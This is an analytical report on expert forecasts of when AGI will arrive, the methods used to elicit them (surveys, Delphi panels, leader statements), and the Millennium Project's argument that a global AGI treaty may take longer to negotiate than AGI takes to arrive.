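# Expert estimates of when AGI will arrive and how long a global treaty would take

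## What is being estimated, and how are experts asked?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Researchers disagree about when it will arrive, and some think it already has. No global treaty governs it. Some advocates of AGI governance, including the Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers, worry that a treaty may come too late. They compare an expert panel's estimate of the years until AGI with an opinion about how long treaty negotiations would take. Because the negotiations are expected to take longer, they argue that governments should start now.

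The argument compares the time until AGI arrives with the time a global treaty would take. The AGI interval runs from a stated date until AGI, under a stated definition. The treaty interval runs from a stated starting point until a treaty is adopted or enters into force, which can happen years after adoption. Subtracting one interval from the other requires knowing what event the respondents had in mind, which date they counted from, and whether they gave a single date, a range or a set of probabilities.

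### The event and the starting date

Expert estimates can differ by decades depending on which event the question describes. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a survey of people attending three AI conferences in the summer of 2018. The survey avoided the word AGI and asked when AI systems would be able to do 50%, 90% or 99% of the tasks that people are paid to do, at the level of a typical human. The median respondent gave even odds within 10 years for 50% of the tasks, 25 years for 90% and 50 years for 99%. For a single broadly capable system doing 90% of the tasks, rather than many narrow systems doing them between them, the median was 32.5 years. Researchers have since given considerably earlier dates, but these answers from the same group were up to 40 years apart, and several of the events could be called "human-level AI".

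The best-known surveys of AI researchers, run by the research group AI Impacts, ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines HLMI as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". That is a higher bar than AGI, which requires only most cognitive work and has no cost condition. On a plain reading, "every task" also includes physical work such as wiring a house. The bar is low in one respect, because respondents were asked to consider feasibility, not adoption, so HLMI could exist before any business had used it. The same surveys also ask about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Respondents place this much later than HLMI, even though the two milestones sound nearly the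 same.

An older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used HLMI to mean something easier, a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. People still confuse the two meanings. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), for example, at one point attaches the Müller and Bostrom wording to dates from the AI Impacts survey. This review, which the American research organisation RAND published in April 2026, is the broadest recent account of how people forecast AGI. Language models drafted most of its prose, which the human researchers directed and checked, and the team does not call it a systematic review. It is more useful as an overview of forecasting methods than as further evidence for any date.

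Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions of AGI in current use. OpenAI's charter defines it by the ability to do most economically valuable work. Some forecasting models require AI to match the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. A psychometric definition scores systems across ten domains of general intelligence, giving GPT-4 27% and GPT-5 57%. "Transformative AI" means AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, regardless of how it does so. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus must write criteria that someone can check, which Sarma and colleagues think narrows the target and probably makes the platforms' dates earlier.

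Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll that used a looser definition of AGI. The outlet Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Of these, 22.3% answered that AGI already exists, which would make the time to AGI zero and leave no chance for a treaty to come first. The poll is small and it is unclear how Cybernews found its respondents, so the percentage deserves little weight.

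Sarma and colleagues also separate three moments that people confuse: when a system with the capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when products and workflows come to depend on it; and when its effects show up in productivity, employment or security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. A treaty to control how anyone builds AGI has to work before the capability exists, but there may be more time for one to share out the economic gains.

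It is easy to count a forecast from the wrong starting date. AI Impacts asked its latest round of questions in December 2024 and published the answers in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reported that researchers in that round gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042, which was 18 years away when they were asked. By publication it was closer to 16 years away, and the respondents had answered without seeing the AI systems released in the nearly two years between. Comparing "18 years" directly with a treaty interval that starts in 2027 is therefore a mistake, because the two are counted from different dates.

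### A date, a range or a distribution

A hypothetical respondent says at the start of 2026 that AGI has a 10% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040. A journalist might report that she expects AGI "about 2040". If a treaty could enter into force in 2034, her answers imply a 10% chance that AGI arrives at least four years before it, and a 26% chance that AGI arrives by 2034 if we draw a straight line between her two points. Someone who read only the journalist's report would think the treaty had six years to spare. A colleague who gives 10% by 2038 and 50% by 2040 would be reported the same way, although on his answers the treaty would very probably be in time.

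Even as a summary of her view, "about 2040" is ambiguous. Such forecasts are usually lopsided, because AGI cannot arrive before today but could arrive very late. A gamma distribution (the curve AI Impacts uses, which has a long right-hand tail) fitted to her two points puts the most likely year at about 2033, the even-odds date at 2040 and the average date at about 2043. She could fairly give any of the three if asked when she expects AGI.

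A range is an improvement only if it comes with a probability. "2030 to 2040" might cover the middle 50% of someone's expectations, or 90% of them, or, as in this case, the years between a 10% and a 50% chance. In the more careful surveys, experts therefore give several pairs of years and probabilities. In the combined answers that Grace and colleagues collected in late 2023, HLMI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Reporting only the 2047 date would leave out the 10% chance that it would arrive within about four years of the survey. The 50% date has since moved up to 2042.

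### Four ways of asking

The first format is a survey of a sampled population. The organisers define a group, invite its members and report how many replied. For the 2024 round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues. Portfolio reports 2,052 responses, about 10%, of which 1,580 remained after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake. A survey like this can show how opinion is spread across a named group, and repeating the question can show whether opinion changes. It cannot show what the roughly 90% who did not reply think, or what people outside the group think. The organisers suspect that staff at the frontier AI companies, a relevant group for AGI forecasts, are under-represented because those companies now publish less at the six venues.

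A Delphi study adds an exchange of reasons. Participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and arguments, and may then revise their own. A Real-Time Delphi has no rounds, and participants can edit their answers at any time until a deadline. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used a Delphi with 272 experts to study AI risks, not AGI dates. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the panel went through three rounds in late 2025. When the organisers asked for everyone's top three concerns out of 24, the most popular choice drew only 26.8%. A Delphi can therefore show where experts still disagree after seeing each other's arguments, and why. It cannot make an invited group a representative sample of a profession, and the group's answers may be wrong even if they converge.

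A repeated panel surveys the same people each time. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute run monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and members of the public, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). When a new sample gives an earlier date than the previous one, the cause may be that experts changed their minds or that different people answered. A fixed panel lets the organisers tell which. They can also score members on short-term questions as these resolve, although people who forecast next year's benchmarks well may not forecast AGI well.

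Panel results can also be misreported. The institute asked its experts what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI most resembled a "rapid progress" scenario, and the average answer was 23%. Its report first presented this as a probability. The institute later restored the original wording, as a commenter noted under *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's launch post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The distinction matters because experts who were all certain that 23% of their colleagues would choose the scenario would put the chance of a majority choosing it at zero.

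The remaining source is a collection of statements by leaders in AI, who were not asked a common question. Sarma and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as writing in 2024 that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026"; in January 2026 he still expected models at the level of Nobel laureates within one to two years. They also quote the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who said human-level AI would take several years if not a decade, with a long tail beyond that. Amodei's "as early as" gives the earliest date in a range, while LeCun's estimate is closer to the middle of one, and the two men are describing different kinds of AI. Averaging their estimates would produce a date that neither holds. Leaders' statements are useful because they may know about unpublished systems, but there is no way to tell whose views they represent. Sarma and colleagues also point out that the companies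 with the shortest timelines are often the ones investing most heavily based on them.

An organiser can avoid differences in wording by putting the same question to every member of a leader panel, a group chosen for prominence or position. The choice of whom to invite, and who accepts, can still bias the results.

None of these formats can show that the answers are accurate, since nobody has a track record on AGI. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 past predictions, which found that experts' dates for AI looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed. They rate the general movement towards earlier dates as a robust signal and the specific dates as a weak one, which seems about right.

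### From many answers to one number

Most headline dates are medians, so half of the respondents gave an earlier date and half a later one. A few extreme answers hardly affect a median. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of a single system able to do 99% of human tasks. The median answer was 50 years, but the mean was 106 because some respondents named dates centuries away.

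AI Impacts asks each respondent for three pairs of years and probabilities, fits a gamma curve to the three points, and averages the curves across respondents. The published 50% date is the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50%, which may differ from the median of the individual 50% dates. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, divides the work into fitting and aggregating, and both steps require judgement. For example, Gruetzemacher and colleagues combined their curves using the median instead of the mean.

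A combined curve can be wide because each expert is unsure or because the experts disagree. Suppose every member of one panel gives 10% by 2030 and 50% by 2040, while in a second panel a third of the members are certain of 2030, a third of 2040 and a third of 2050. Both panels have a median of 2040. Most members of the second panel must be wrong, and finding out who is right would settle the date, whereas nobody in the first panel claims to know it. The narrow band that a statistician draws around an average shows how precisely the average has been estimated, not how widely the forecasts vary. That band shrank in the AI Impacts results between 2022 and 2023, but Grace and colleagues warn that this came from a larger sample, not from researchers' forecasts converging.

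Some experts think AGI will never happen. In the 2018 survey, 15 of the 164 people who finished gave at least one answer of more than 5,000 years, which the researchers interpreted as "never" and excluded from the numerical analysis. Leaving out such answers, or asking "if AGI arrives, when?", produces a forecast that is conditional on AGI arriving. Suppose someone gives a 70% chance that AGI arrives at all and, if it does, even odds that it arrives by 2045. Her overall probability of AGI by 2045 is 35%, and her overall even-odds date is later. Quoting 2045 without the condition makes AGI seem nearer than she thinks it is.

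The HLMI question sets a different kind of condition by having respondents assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". A war over Taiwan's chip factories would presumably violate that assumption. A treaty that stopped the largest AI projects might violate it too, in which case the forecast applies to a world without the treaty.

### The stages of a treaty

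"Time to a treaty" is no more definite than "time to AGI" until someone names a start and a finish. A global treaty normally passes through these stages:

1. **Mandate.** States agree, often through a United Nations resolution or a conference decision, to negotiate on a given subject.
2. **Negotiation.** Delegations draft the text and bargain over it.
3. **Adoption.** The negotiating states settle the final wording, by consensus or by vote. It does not yet bind anyone.
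4. **Signature.** Governments signal that they intend to join. For most treaties of this kind a signature alone does not make a state a party.
5. **Ratification.** Each state completes its own procedure, which often includes a vote in parliament, and formally consents to be bound.
6. **Entry into force.** The treaty starts to bind the states that have ratified it, once they meet the condition written into the text. Usually that is a number of ratifications, and sometimes particular states must be among them.
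7. **Working inspection.** Where the treaty calls for checks, an organisation has the staff, money, access and techniques to carry them out.

Suppose states agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty at the start of 2027, adopt a text in 2030, bring it into force in 2033 and have inspectors at work in 2035. The treaty then takes three years to adopt, six to enter into force and eight to begin inspections. All three figures grow if the count starts at the first serious proposal, perhaps several years before the mandate. If AGI arrives in 2034, the treaty is already in force, but no one can yet verify that the parties are complying. A treaty also binds only the states that have joined, so it can enter into force on schedule without binding the country with the most advanced AI companies.

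## Where does the claim that a treaty may take longer than AGI come from?

The claim comes from Jerome Glenn, the futurist who heads the Millennium Project. In *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, Glenn writes that it "may take ten, twenty, or more years" to create and ratify an AGI treaty and establish a global governance system. He adds that some experts believe AGI is possible within ten to twenty years. The paper is undated, but the latest event in it is a December 2022 conference. Glenn later submitted it to the consultation on the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology.

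Glenn's two ranges are almost identical, and the treaty's is longer only because it includes "or more." Both ranges describe what could happen. A treaty may take that long, and some experts think AGI is possible that soon. Glenn was pointing out that the treaty might come second, not predicting that it would, and he concluded that work should begin as soon as possible.

### The sources behind the two figures

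Glenn does cite sources for when AGI might arrive, but they are weak: a web page where the firm AIMultiple collects expert opinions, an article on a technology news site, and a question on Metaculus. One edition of the AIMultiple page has "AGI / singularity by 2060" in its title, yet Glenn cites the page for the statement that some developers think AGI is possible within ten years. The Metaculus question concerns "weakly general" AI, which sounds like an easier target than the AGI Glenn describes, which solves novel problems about as well as people do and also rewrites its own code so that it keeps getting smarter. He also mentions sceptics and cites a book arguing that machines will never rule the world.

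He cites no source for the treaty figure, and none of the paper's 44 endnotes is about how long treaties take. He mentions that states agreed on nuclear controls during the Cold War, and that the international climate panel, the IPCC, has not led to a governance system for the climate. He could have estimated a duration from either case, but he does not.

Glenn uses the figure again later in the paper for nearly the opposite purpose. He tells people who worry that early rules would stifle AGI that they overestimate how fast governments can act. International agreements and the first steps of implementation are "likely to take ten or more years", he writes, so developers would have at least that long before anyone could enforce a rule. He has changed "may" to "likely" but still gives no source. The reply also fits badly with the abstract, because if AGI arrives in ten years, a decade without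 enforceable rules is what he is warning against. Elsewhere he writes that AGI will probably take ten more years, so there is time to draw up a list of safety conditions for it and revisit the list repeatedly.

Ten years or more may well be right. Glenn has spent decades in futures research and has worked with governments and UN organisations, so his guess is informed. But it is loosely specified, since he names no starting point, and his endpoint is late because it includes the governance system as well as ratification.

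### What the 55 leaders were asked

The Millennium Project's *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023), the first phase of a study on governing AGI, had 55 participants, including many of the best-known people in the field. The two intervals did not come from them, because Glenn's paper came before the study. An appendix to the study contains a list of governance models drawn from the paper, which the European Commission had contracted as input for planning its research programme.

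The project's steering committee reviewed articles, conference proceedings and online sources, wrote 22 questions and picked 55 "AGI experts and thought leaders", mostly from the United States, China, Britain, Canada, the European Union and Russia. It invited them to answer whichever questions they preferred. Some gave interviews, some wrote answers, and for the rest the team collected statements they had already made online. In slides from November 2023, the Millennium Project (2023) reported interviewing about 25 people and documenting the views of another 30, so more than half of the participants may never have seen the questions.

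The list of 55 includes Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Bill Gates, a PhD student, a science fiction writer and a podcast host, and six of the 55 are anonymous. Only Altman's entry names an outside source (YouTube and OpenAI's blog). ChatGPT, which is not on the list, answered two of the questions. Later descriptions make the exercise sound more like a completed questionnaire than it was. For instance, the publisher of Glenn's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) advertises the views of Musk, Altman and Gates "on 22 critical questions".

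The questions cover the origins, values, governance and control of AGI. None asks for a date, a number of years or a probability for either AGI or a treaty, so participants volunteered everything they said about timing. The opening question, which asks how participants envision the path from today's AI to AGI, comes closest to asking for a date for AGI. On diplomacy, participants could explain how to manage international cooperation during an "arms race", what enforcement powers a treaty would need, and how agreements could stop the race from going faster than expected.

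### What they volunteered about AGI

Of the 31 people who answered the opening question, seven gave some kind of timescale for AGI. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thought AGI was possible "in just a few years, maybe within a decade". Ben Goertzel, who runs the AI company SingularityNET, said it might take just a few years, with superintelligence soon after. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, saw a "significant probability" that superhuman AI was a few years away. An anonymous retired OECD specialist in AGI risk thought AGI could come within one to five years. Bart Selman of Cornell University thought general AI was possible by 2025, but that year has passed without agreement on whether AGI exists.

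Two other researchers gave longer timescales. Geoffrey Hinton, another of the pioneers, had until recently expected general-purpose AI to take 20 to 50 years. He now thought it might take 20 years or less and would not completely rule out five. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, thought the missing ideas would take at least a decade to emerge and perhaps another decade to work at the scale of AGI. He thought the whole process could take considerably longer.

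Others did not give a number. Daphne Koller of Stanford University thought AGI was closer than it had been but still far away. Her colleague Fei-Fei Li expected it to arrive relatively soon, but slowly enough for people to adapt. Lambert Hogenhout, a technology official at the UN Secretariat, did not expect an identifiable moment when AGI arrives, because people keep redefining it as the systems improve.

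These answers cannot be combined into an estimate. Hinton's comes closest to a probability distribution, with most of the probability within 20 years and a little within five. Bengio didn't say how large a "significant" probability was, and he meant superhuman AI, which is more demanding than AGI. The Millennium Project wrote in its introduction that AGI "could arrive in less than ten years". That is a fair reading of several participants but not an estimate from the whole panel, and Russell's answer alone points to 20 years or more.

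### What they volunteered about diplomacy

None of the participants said how many years a treaty would take, but several thought diplomacy would be too slow. Irakli Beridze, who works on AI at the UN's crime and justice research institute, warned that the technology could "easily outpace any international negotiations". He wanted every major AGI country and the private sector to take part, with a verification system they all trusted. As far as he knew, nobody was yet discussing a UN convention on AGI. These views suggest a long process, but they don't support an estimate of ten years any more than five or thirty.

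Goertzel called it "kind of hopeless" to expect governments to keep up with AI, and thought voluntary agreements among companies and laboratories could develop faster. He also predicted that countries would sign treaties to slow AGI and then disobey them. That objection would apply even to a treaty finished in two years.

An anonymous respondent from the Russian Academy of Sciences went further and said that serious global cooperation was impossible and that no treaty could stop a race between countries. On that view, an early start would achieve nothing. The other anonymous Russian, from the Higher School of Economics, disagreed, saying that cooperation had worked in space exploration, nuclear security and healthcare, and that AGI governance could borrow from all three. Bengio was also hopeful. He pointed out that the superpowers had signed nuclear treaties during the Cold War, and he expected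 China to negotiate.

Dan Faggella, who runs an AI research firm, thought countries might not agree on anything until after a major AI disaster. If he is right, the wait for a treaty depends mostly on when the disaster happens, so an estimate in years means little. The retired OECD specialist proposed starting with American law, then an agreement between the United States and China, then other countries as they caught up. A universal agreement would be necessary in the end, but a few domestic laws and bilateral deals might be enough in the short term, in which case the treaty needed before AGI would be much smaller.

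Phase 1 shows that informed people doubted whether diplomacy could keep pace with AI, but it provides no evidence for the figure of ten or twenty years. In a second phase, 335 people assessed possible regulations and governance models, according to the Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*.

### The panel for the UN Council of Presidents

On the basis of this study, the UN Council of Presidents of the General Assembly (UNCPGA) asked Glenn to form and chair an expert panel on AGI. The Council consists of former presidents of the Assembly, according to dw2's *Governance of the transition to AGI* (2025), a blog post by David Wood of the Millennium Project's AGI team. The Council does not speak for the member states, and the panel's members served in a personal capacity. The press sometimes treated the panel as speaking for the UN, as in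 NDTV's *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action*.

The nine members were Glenn, Bengio, Russell, Renan Araujo, Joon Ho Kwak, Jaan Tallinn, Mariana Todorova, José Jaime Villalobos and Lan Xue. Five of them had already been involved in Phase 1, so the panel provides little independent check on that study. Bengio, Russell and Tallinn had been among the 55 participants, and Glenn and Todorova had been on the team that ran it.

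The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025) announced the panel's report in May 2025. The panel defined AGI as AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence across a broad range of tasks, and warned that it could emerge "within this decade". That presumably means by about 2030, though it could also be read as within ten years. The Korean summary, UNCPGA's *인공 일반 지능(AGI)으로의 전환 거버넌스* (2025), instead says that experts predict AGI within this century, which looks like a translation error.

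To support the panel's expectation of fast progress, the Dutch version of UNCPGA (2025) cites the testing organisation METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI systems can complete, the International AI Safety Report, and a paper on whether AI could speed up its own development. This published research is better evidence than Glenn's paper offered two years earlier, but it concerns the pace of progress and does not give a date for AGI. Russell was a member of the panel, although in 2023 he had estimated that AGI was two decades or more away. He may have changed his mind, or he may have been willing to say that AGI "could" come sooner than he expected.

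The panel recommended a special session of the General Assembly on AGI, which would consider four things:

- a global observatory to track AGI research and warn member states of dangers;
- an international system of best practices and certification for secure and trustworthy AGI;
- a UN Framework Convention on AGI, with shared objectives and flexible protocols;
- a study of whether a UN agency for AGI would be feasible.

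Of these proposals, only the convention is clearly a treaty. Glenn (2026) describes it in more detail. It would set red lines for development and sort AGI into tiers of risk, each with its own level of international action, from standards and licences up to joint research facilities for the most dangerous work. States could probably carry out some of the panel's other proposals, such as setting up an observatory or certifying systems, well before the convention entered into force.

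Progress since then has been slow. A year after the report came out, Glenn (2026) was still proposing that member states request the special session, which might one day lead to a mandate to negotiate. His May 2026 slides for the Council, *Artificial General Intelligence*, also quote Bengio, a co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, who regretted that the panel had no working group on AGI. Bengio said its members worried much more about current harms, and some of them pushed back against anything more hypothetical.

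### How the AGI figure moved and the treaty figure did not

The expected wait for AGI has become much shorter in documents by Glenn and the Millennium Project. An open letter with 230 signatories, reported in Mindplex's *UN General Assembly President Requested to Convene Special Session* (2024), came between Phase 1 and the panel. In his January 2026 essay, Glenn quoted former Google head Eric Schmidt as saying in 2025 that the "San Francisco Consensus" was three to five years. By May 2026, Glenn wrote that it was two to five years.

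| Date of the statement | What it says about AGI | Years implied | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the end of 2022 | Some experts think it possible within ten to twenty years | 2032–2042 | Glenn's paper |
| 2023 | Could arrive in less than ten years | Before 2033 | The Millennium Project, Phase 1 |
| September 2024 | Many unregulated versions possible within the coming decade | By 2034 | Open letter, in Mindplex |
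| May 2025 | Could emerge within this decade | By about 2030 | UN Council panel, in The Millennium Project |
| 2025 | Achievable in three to five years | 2028–2030 | Schmidt, quoted by Glenn |
| May 2026 | Self-improving AGI possible in two to five years | 2028–2031 | Glenn's slides |

Glenn later changed his definition of AGI, dividing it into stages in his May 2026 slides. "Early AGI" equals or surpasses people in diverse cognitive tasks, and some say it is already here. "Mid AGI" can rewrite its own code and improve itself, and he puts it two to five years away. The AGI in his original paper could also rewrite its own code, so the fair comparison is with his earlier estimate of ten to twenty years.

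The sources of the figure also changed. The original range drew on a collection of expert opinions and a public forecasting question, while Schmidt was describing a mood in the technology industry in a city whose companies are trying to build AGI. AI researchers generally expect a longer wait. In the AI Impacts surveys, their forecasts reach a 50% chance of HLMI, a harder target than AGI, in the 2040s. Glenn's recent figures are best read as the early end of expert opinion. Planning for them is reasonable as long as nobody presents them as typical.

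The Phase 1 report, the announcement of the panel's findings, the January 2026 essay and the May 2026 slides, all from the same period, give no estimate, old or new, of how many years a treaty would take. Glenn writes only that global governance will be "complex and difficult to achieve".

Counting from May 2026, the old treaty estimate of ten to twenty years gives 2036 to 2046, while the new AGI estimate of two to five years gives 2028 to 2031. In the original paper the two ranges overlapped, and an early start could plausibly decide which came first. Now they are at least five years apart, and on Glenn's own numbers a treaty begun tomorrow would arrive after AGI. He seems to recognise the problem, since he writes in the January essay that this "cannot be a business-as-usual effort" and that political leaders must act with unprecedented speed. His appeal to shorten the treaty interval makes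 sense only if ten years is the normal pace and not a minimum.

### The argument at its strongest

The best version of the argument works even if both figures are inaccurate. Nobody can rule out AGI arriving within the next several years, before a treaty is in place. If governance has to come first, every year of delay raises the chance that it will be too late, even if AGI is most likely to arrive in the 2040s. Preparing too early would do far less harm than being caught without any rules, so governments should begin now, before the experts agree on a date. People buy insurance for the same reason, and a sceptic cannot answer the argument just by saying that AGI will probably take longer.

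The premise about AGI has the most support from experts, who have said in interviews, speeches and surveys that it could come soon. The Millennium Project did not elicit this premise, since Phase 1 collected remarks without asking for dates or probabilities. That weakness is tolerable because the argument is about what cannot be ruled out. If even a few well-informed people take seriously the possibility that AGI will arrive within five years, it is worth planning for.

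The premise about treaties is Glenn's assertion. His weaker claim, that a treaty might take longer than AGI, hardly needs a survey. The specific figure for how long a treaty would take does need one, because governments would prepare differently for a treaty that takes four years than for one that takes twenty.

Glenn also argues that governance must come before AGI, because afterwards AGI would develop too quickly for regulators to catch up. Several Phase 1 participants agreed, including Yudong Yang of Alibaba's research institute, who feared that AGI might already be in control by the time governments reacted to a disaster. The premise that AGI would develop this quickly is more convincing for AGI that rewrites its own code than for a system that does most office work as well as people do. Glenn wants governance that adapts as AGI changes, can be enforced everywhere, and exists before AGI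 does. He concedes that this combination "seems impossible", but says people once thought the same of human flight and landing on the moon.

It is plausible but unproven that an earlier start would bring an earlier treaty. Glenn suggests that the European Union draft its own text to speed up agreement among the others, and by May 2026 Villalobos was leading work on a draft treaty at the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. A ready text would save some drafting time, but it would not make an unwilling government agree to be bound. If Faggella is right about the need for a disaster, work done in the years before it would make little difference.

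The participants disagreed most about whether starting early carries little risk. Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington thought current efforts to govern AI would do more harm than good, because policy makers were regulating something they did not understand. Goertzel expected large corporations to capture strict rules and use them to shut out competitors. The respondent from the Russian Academy of Sciences suspected that a global regime would quietly preserve the leading country's advantage. Even the retired OECD specialist, who favoured strong controls, feared that someone might take over the regime and abuse it. These objections are mostly to binding rules and apply much less to an observatory, a feasibility study or a draft text, so the case for starting those now is stronger than the case for rushing a treaty into force.

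## How does a Delphi study work, and does it improve estimates?

The Millennium Project ran the second phase of its AGI study as a Real-Time Delphi. Organisers choose a Delphi when they want a group's judgement but worry that people in a meeting would defer to whoever is senior or loud. In experiments, the method usually improves on a single round of questions, though often not by much, and it works only if people change their answers for good reasons.

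### The classic procedure

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer worked on the first Delphi study at RAND in the early 1950s and published it in 1963 as *An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts*. Seven experts took the viewpoint of a Soviet planner and estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a given amount.

A classic Delphi has five steps:

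1. The organisers choose a panel and write the questions. Panel members do not learn who gave which answer.
2. Each member answers alone, usually with reasons.
3. The organisers summarise the answers, typically as a median and a range, and collect the arguments.
4. They send the summary back, and each member keeps or changes the original answer. Members far from the median may have to explain why.
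5. The organisers repeat this for a fixed number of rounds, or until the answers stop moving. The last summary is the result.

In a Delphi study at RAND, the experts' first estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs. After five questionnaires, they ranged from 167 to 360. Nobody has ever found out whether the right number was in that range.

Saeri and colleagues, who used a Delphi to study AI risks, give two reasons for the procedure. Anonymity and written arguments bring out real disagreements with less pressure to conform. Repeated rounds also remove false disagreements, where two people differ only because they read a definition differently. The second reason matters a lot for AGI, because people whose dates are decades apart may just be using different definitions of it. A round of comments could reveal this even if neither side has information the other lacks.

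### What the real-time version changes

Adam Pease and Theodore Gordon, who had worked with Helmer on a large RAND forecasting study in 1964, described the Real-Time Delphi in 2006. It replaces the rounds with a website that shows the answers and comments so far. This saves the organisers months of work, and nobody has to wait for a slow colleague to finish a round.

The drawback is that participants do not all get the same feedback. The first visitor sees an almost empty page, while someone who arrives on the last day can read everyone else's arguments. A first visitor who never returns has only filled in an ordinary survey, and the final result mixes such answers with better-informed ones. To find out how much participants revised their answers, the organisers have to keep the earlier versions and report what changed.

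### Why agreement is not accuracy

Suppose five people estimate how many years remain until AGI, and their median estimate is 16. The table shows two ways they might revise their estimates. In the first, everyone moves halfway towards the median. In the second, one of them, Dev, explains that building power plants for data centres will take longer than the others assume, and they move towards his estimate.

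| | First answer | Everyone moves halfway to the median | Dev persuades the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 11 | 20 |
| Bo | 10 | 13 | 22 |
| Carla | 16 | 16 | 28 |
| Dev | 30 | 23 | 30 |
| Ewa | 60 | 38 | 45 |
| **Median** | **16** | **16** | **28** |
| **Gap between lowest and highest** | **54** | **27** | **25** |

If AGI turns out to be 40 years away, the first revision leaves the median 24 years too early and narrows the group's range so that it no longer includes the correct answer. The second revision halves the error to 12 years. But if AGI is 12 years away, Dev has persuaded the group in the second revision to move its median from four years too late to 16 years too late. Both revisions shrink the gap between the lowest and highest answers by about half, so an organiser who looked only at the convergence could not tell them apart.

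Supporters of the Delphi method expect it to improve estimates on average because people who know less should be less sure of their estimates and so change them more. This would move the group's answer towards those who know more. That is plausible when people can judge how much they know, but less plausible for the date of AGI, where confident people give very different dates.

### The experiments

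Gene Rowe and George Wright collected the controlled studies of Delphi in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), which is still the usual starting point. Delphi was more accurate than the average of people who had answered once, without any contact, in twelve studies, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. Compared with groups that talked freely, it was more accurate in five comparisons, less accurate in one and equally accurate in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that it outperformed other structured group methods.

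Those are good results, but many of the panels were made up of students, and many of the questions had answers the experimenters could look up. The feedback was often just a median or a set of numbers, without the arguments that are supposed to make a Delphi work. So the experiments may understate what a well-run expert panel can do, but they may also overstate it, since estimating a fact someone can look up is not much like forecasting a technology nobody has built.

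Later experiments show more modest gains. In *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets on an estimation task* (2011), Andreas Graefe and J. Scott Armstrong had 227 people estimate ten percentages. Overall, the four methods did not differ significantly in accuracy. Delphi beat face-to-face meetings on two questions and matched them on the other eight. It was also more accurate than a plain average of the participants' separate estimates. That comparison matters most here because an ordinary survey provides a plain average.

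In another experiment from 2011, Fergus Bolger and colleagues examined why people revise their estimates. Majority opinion was the strongest influence, whether or not participants saw each other's reasons. This is a problem for the theory because it means real panels often behave more like the first revision in the table than the second.

A Delphi study would therefore probably give slightly more accurate estimates of when AGI will arrive than asking the same people once. The choice of panel and the definition of AGI matter much more, and can shift the estimate by decades. No experiment has tested the method on a question like this, and none can until AGI arrives.

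### The Millennium Project's Phase 2

Phase 2 was open from 15 November to 31 December 2023. The Millennium Project's national branches, called nodes, and its other contacts recruited the panel, according to its report *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024). The Millennium Project also posted an open invitation, *AGI global governance Real-Time Delphi* (2023), to everyone studying or working on the subject. The invitation stated that someone had recommended the reader for their experience, but it was on a public web page and included the access code.

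Phase 1 had gathered the views of AGI experts and other prominent people. The organisers wanted a broader group because they argued that trusted governance would also need diplomats, lawyers, politicians and philosophers. About 39% of the participants were from Europe, 22% from North America, 19% from Latin America, 17% from Asia and 3% from Africa. The named participants include Stuart Russell, Gordon, Glenn himself and two science fiction authors. This mix is sensible for collecting objections to a proposal, but would be strange for estimating when engineers will build AGI.

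The best figure for the size of the study's panel is 229, the number of people who gave at least one answer. The Millennium Project reports that 338 people from 65 countries signed in and that 113 of them gave no answers. There is a minor discrepancy in these counts, because 229 and 113 add up to 342. Other accounts, including The Millennium Project's *Future AI* (2026), give the total as 335 people from 65 countries. That is roughly the number who opened the questionnaire, and about a third of them answered nothing.

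The publisher, De Gruyter Brill, advertises a panel from 47 countries rather than 65. It is probably counting only the participants named in the appendix to the Phase 2 report, who come from 47 countries, while the figure of 65 covers everyone who signed in.

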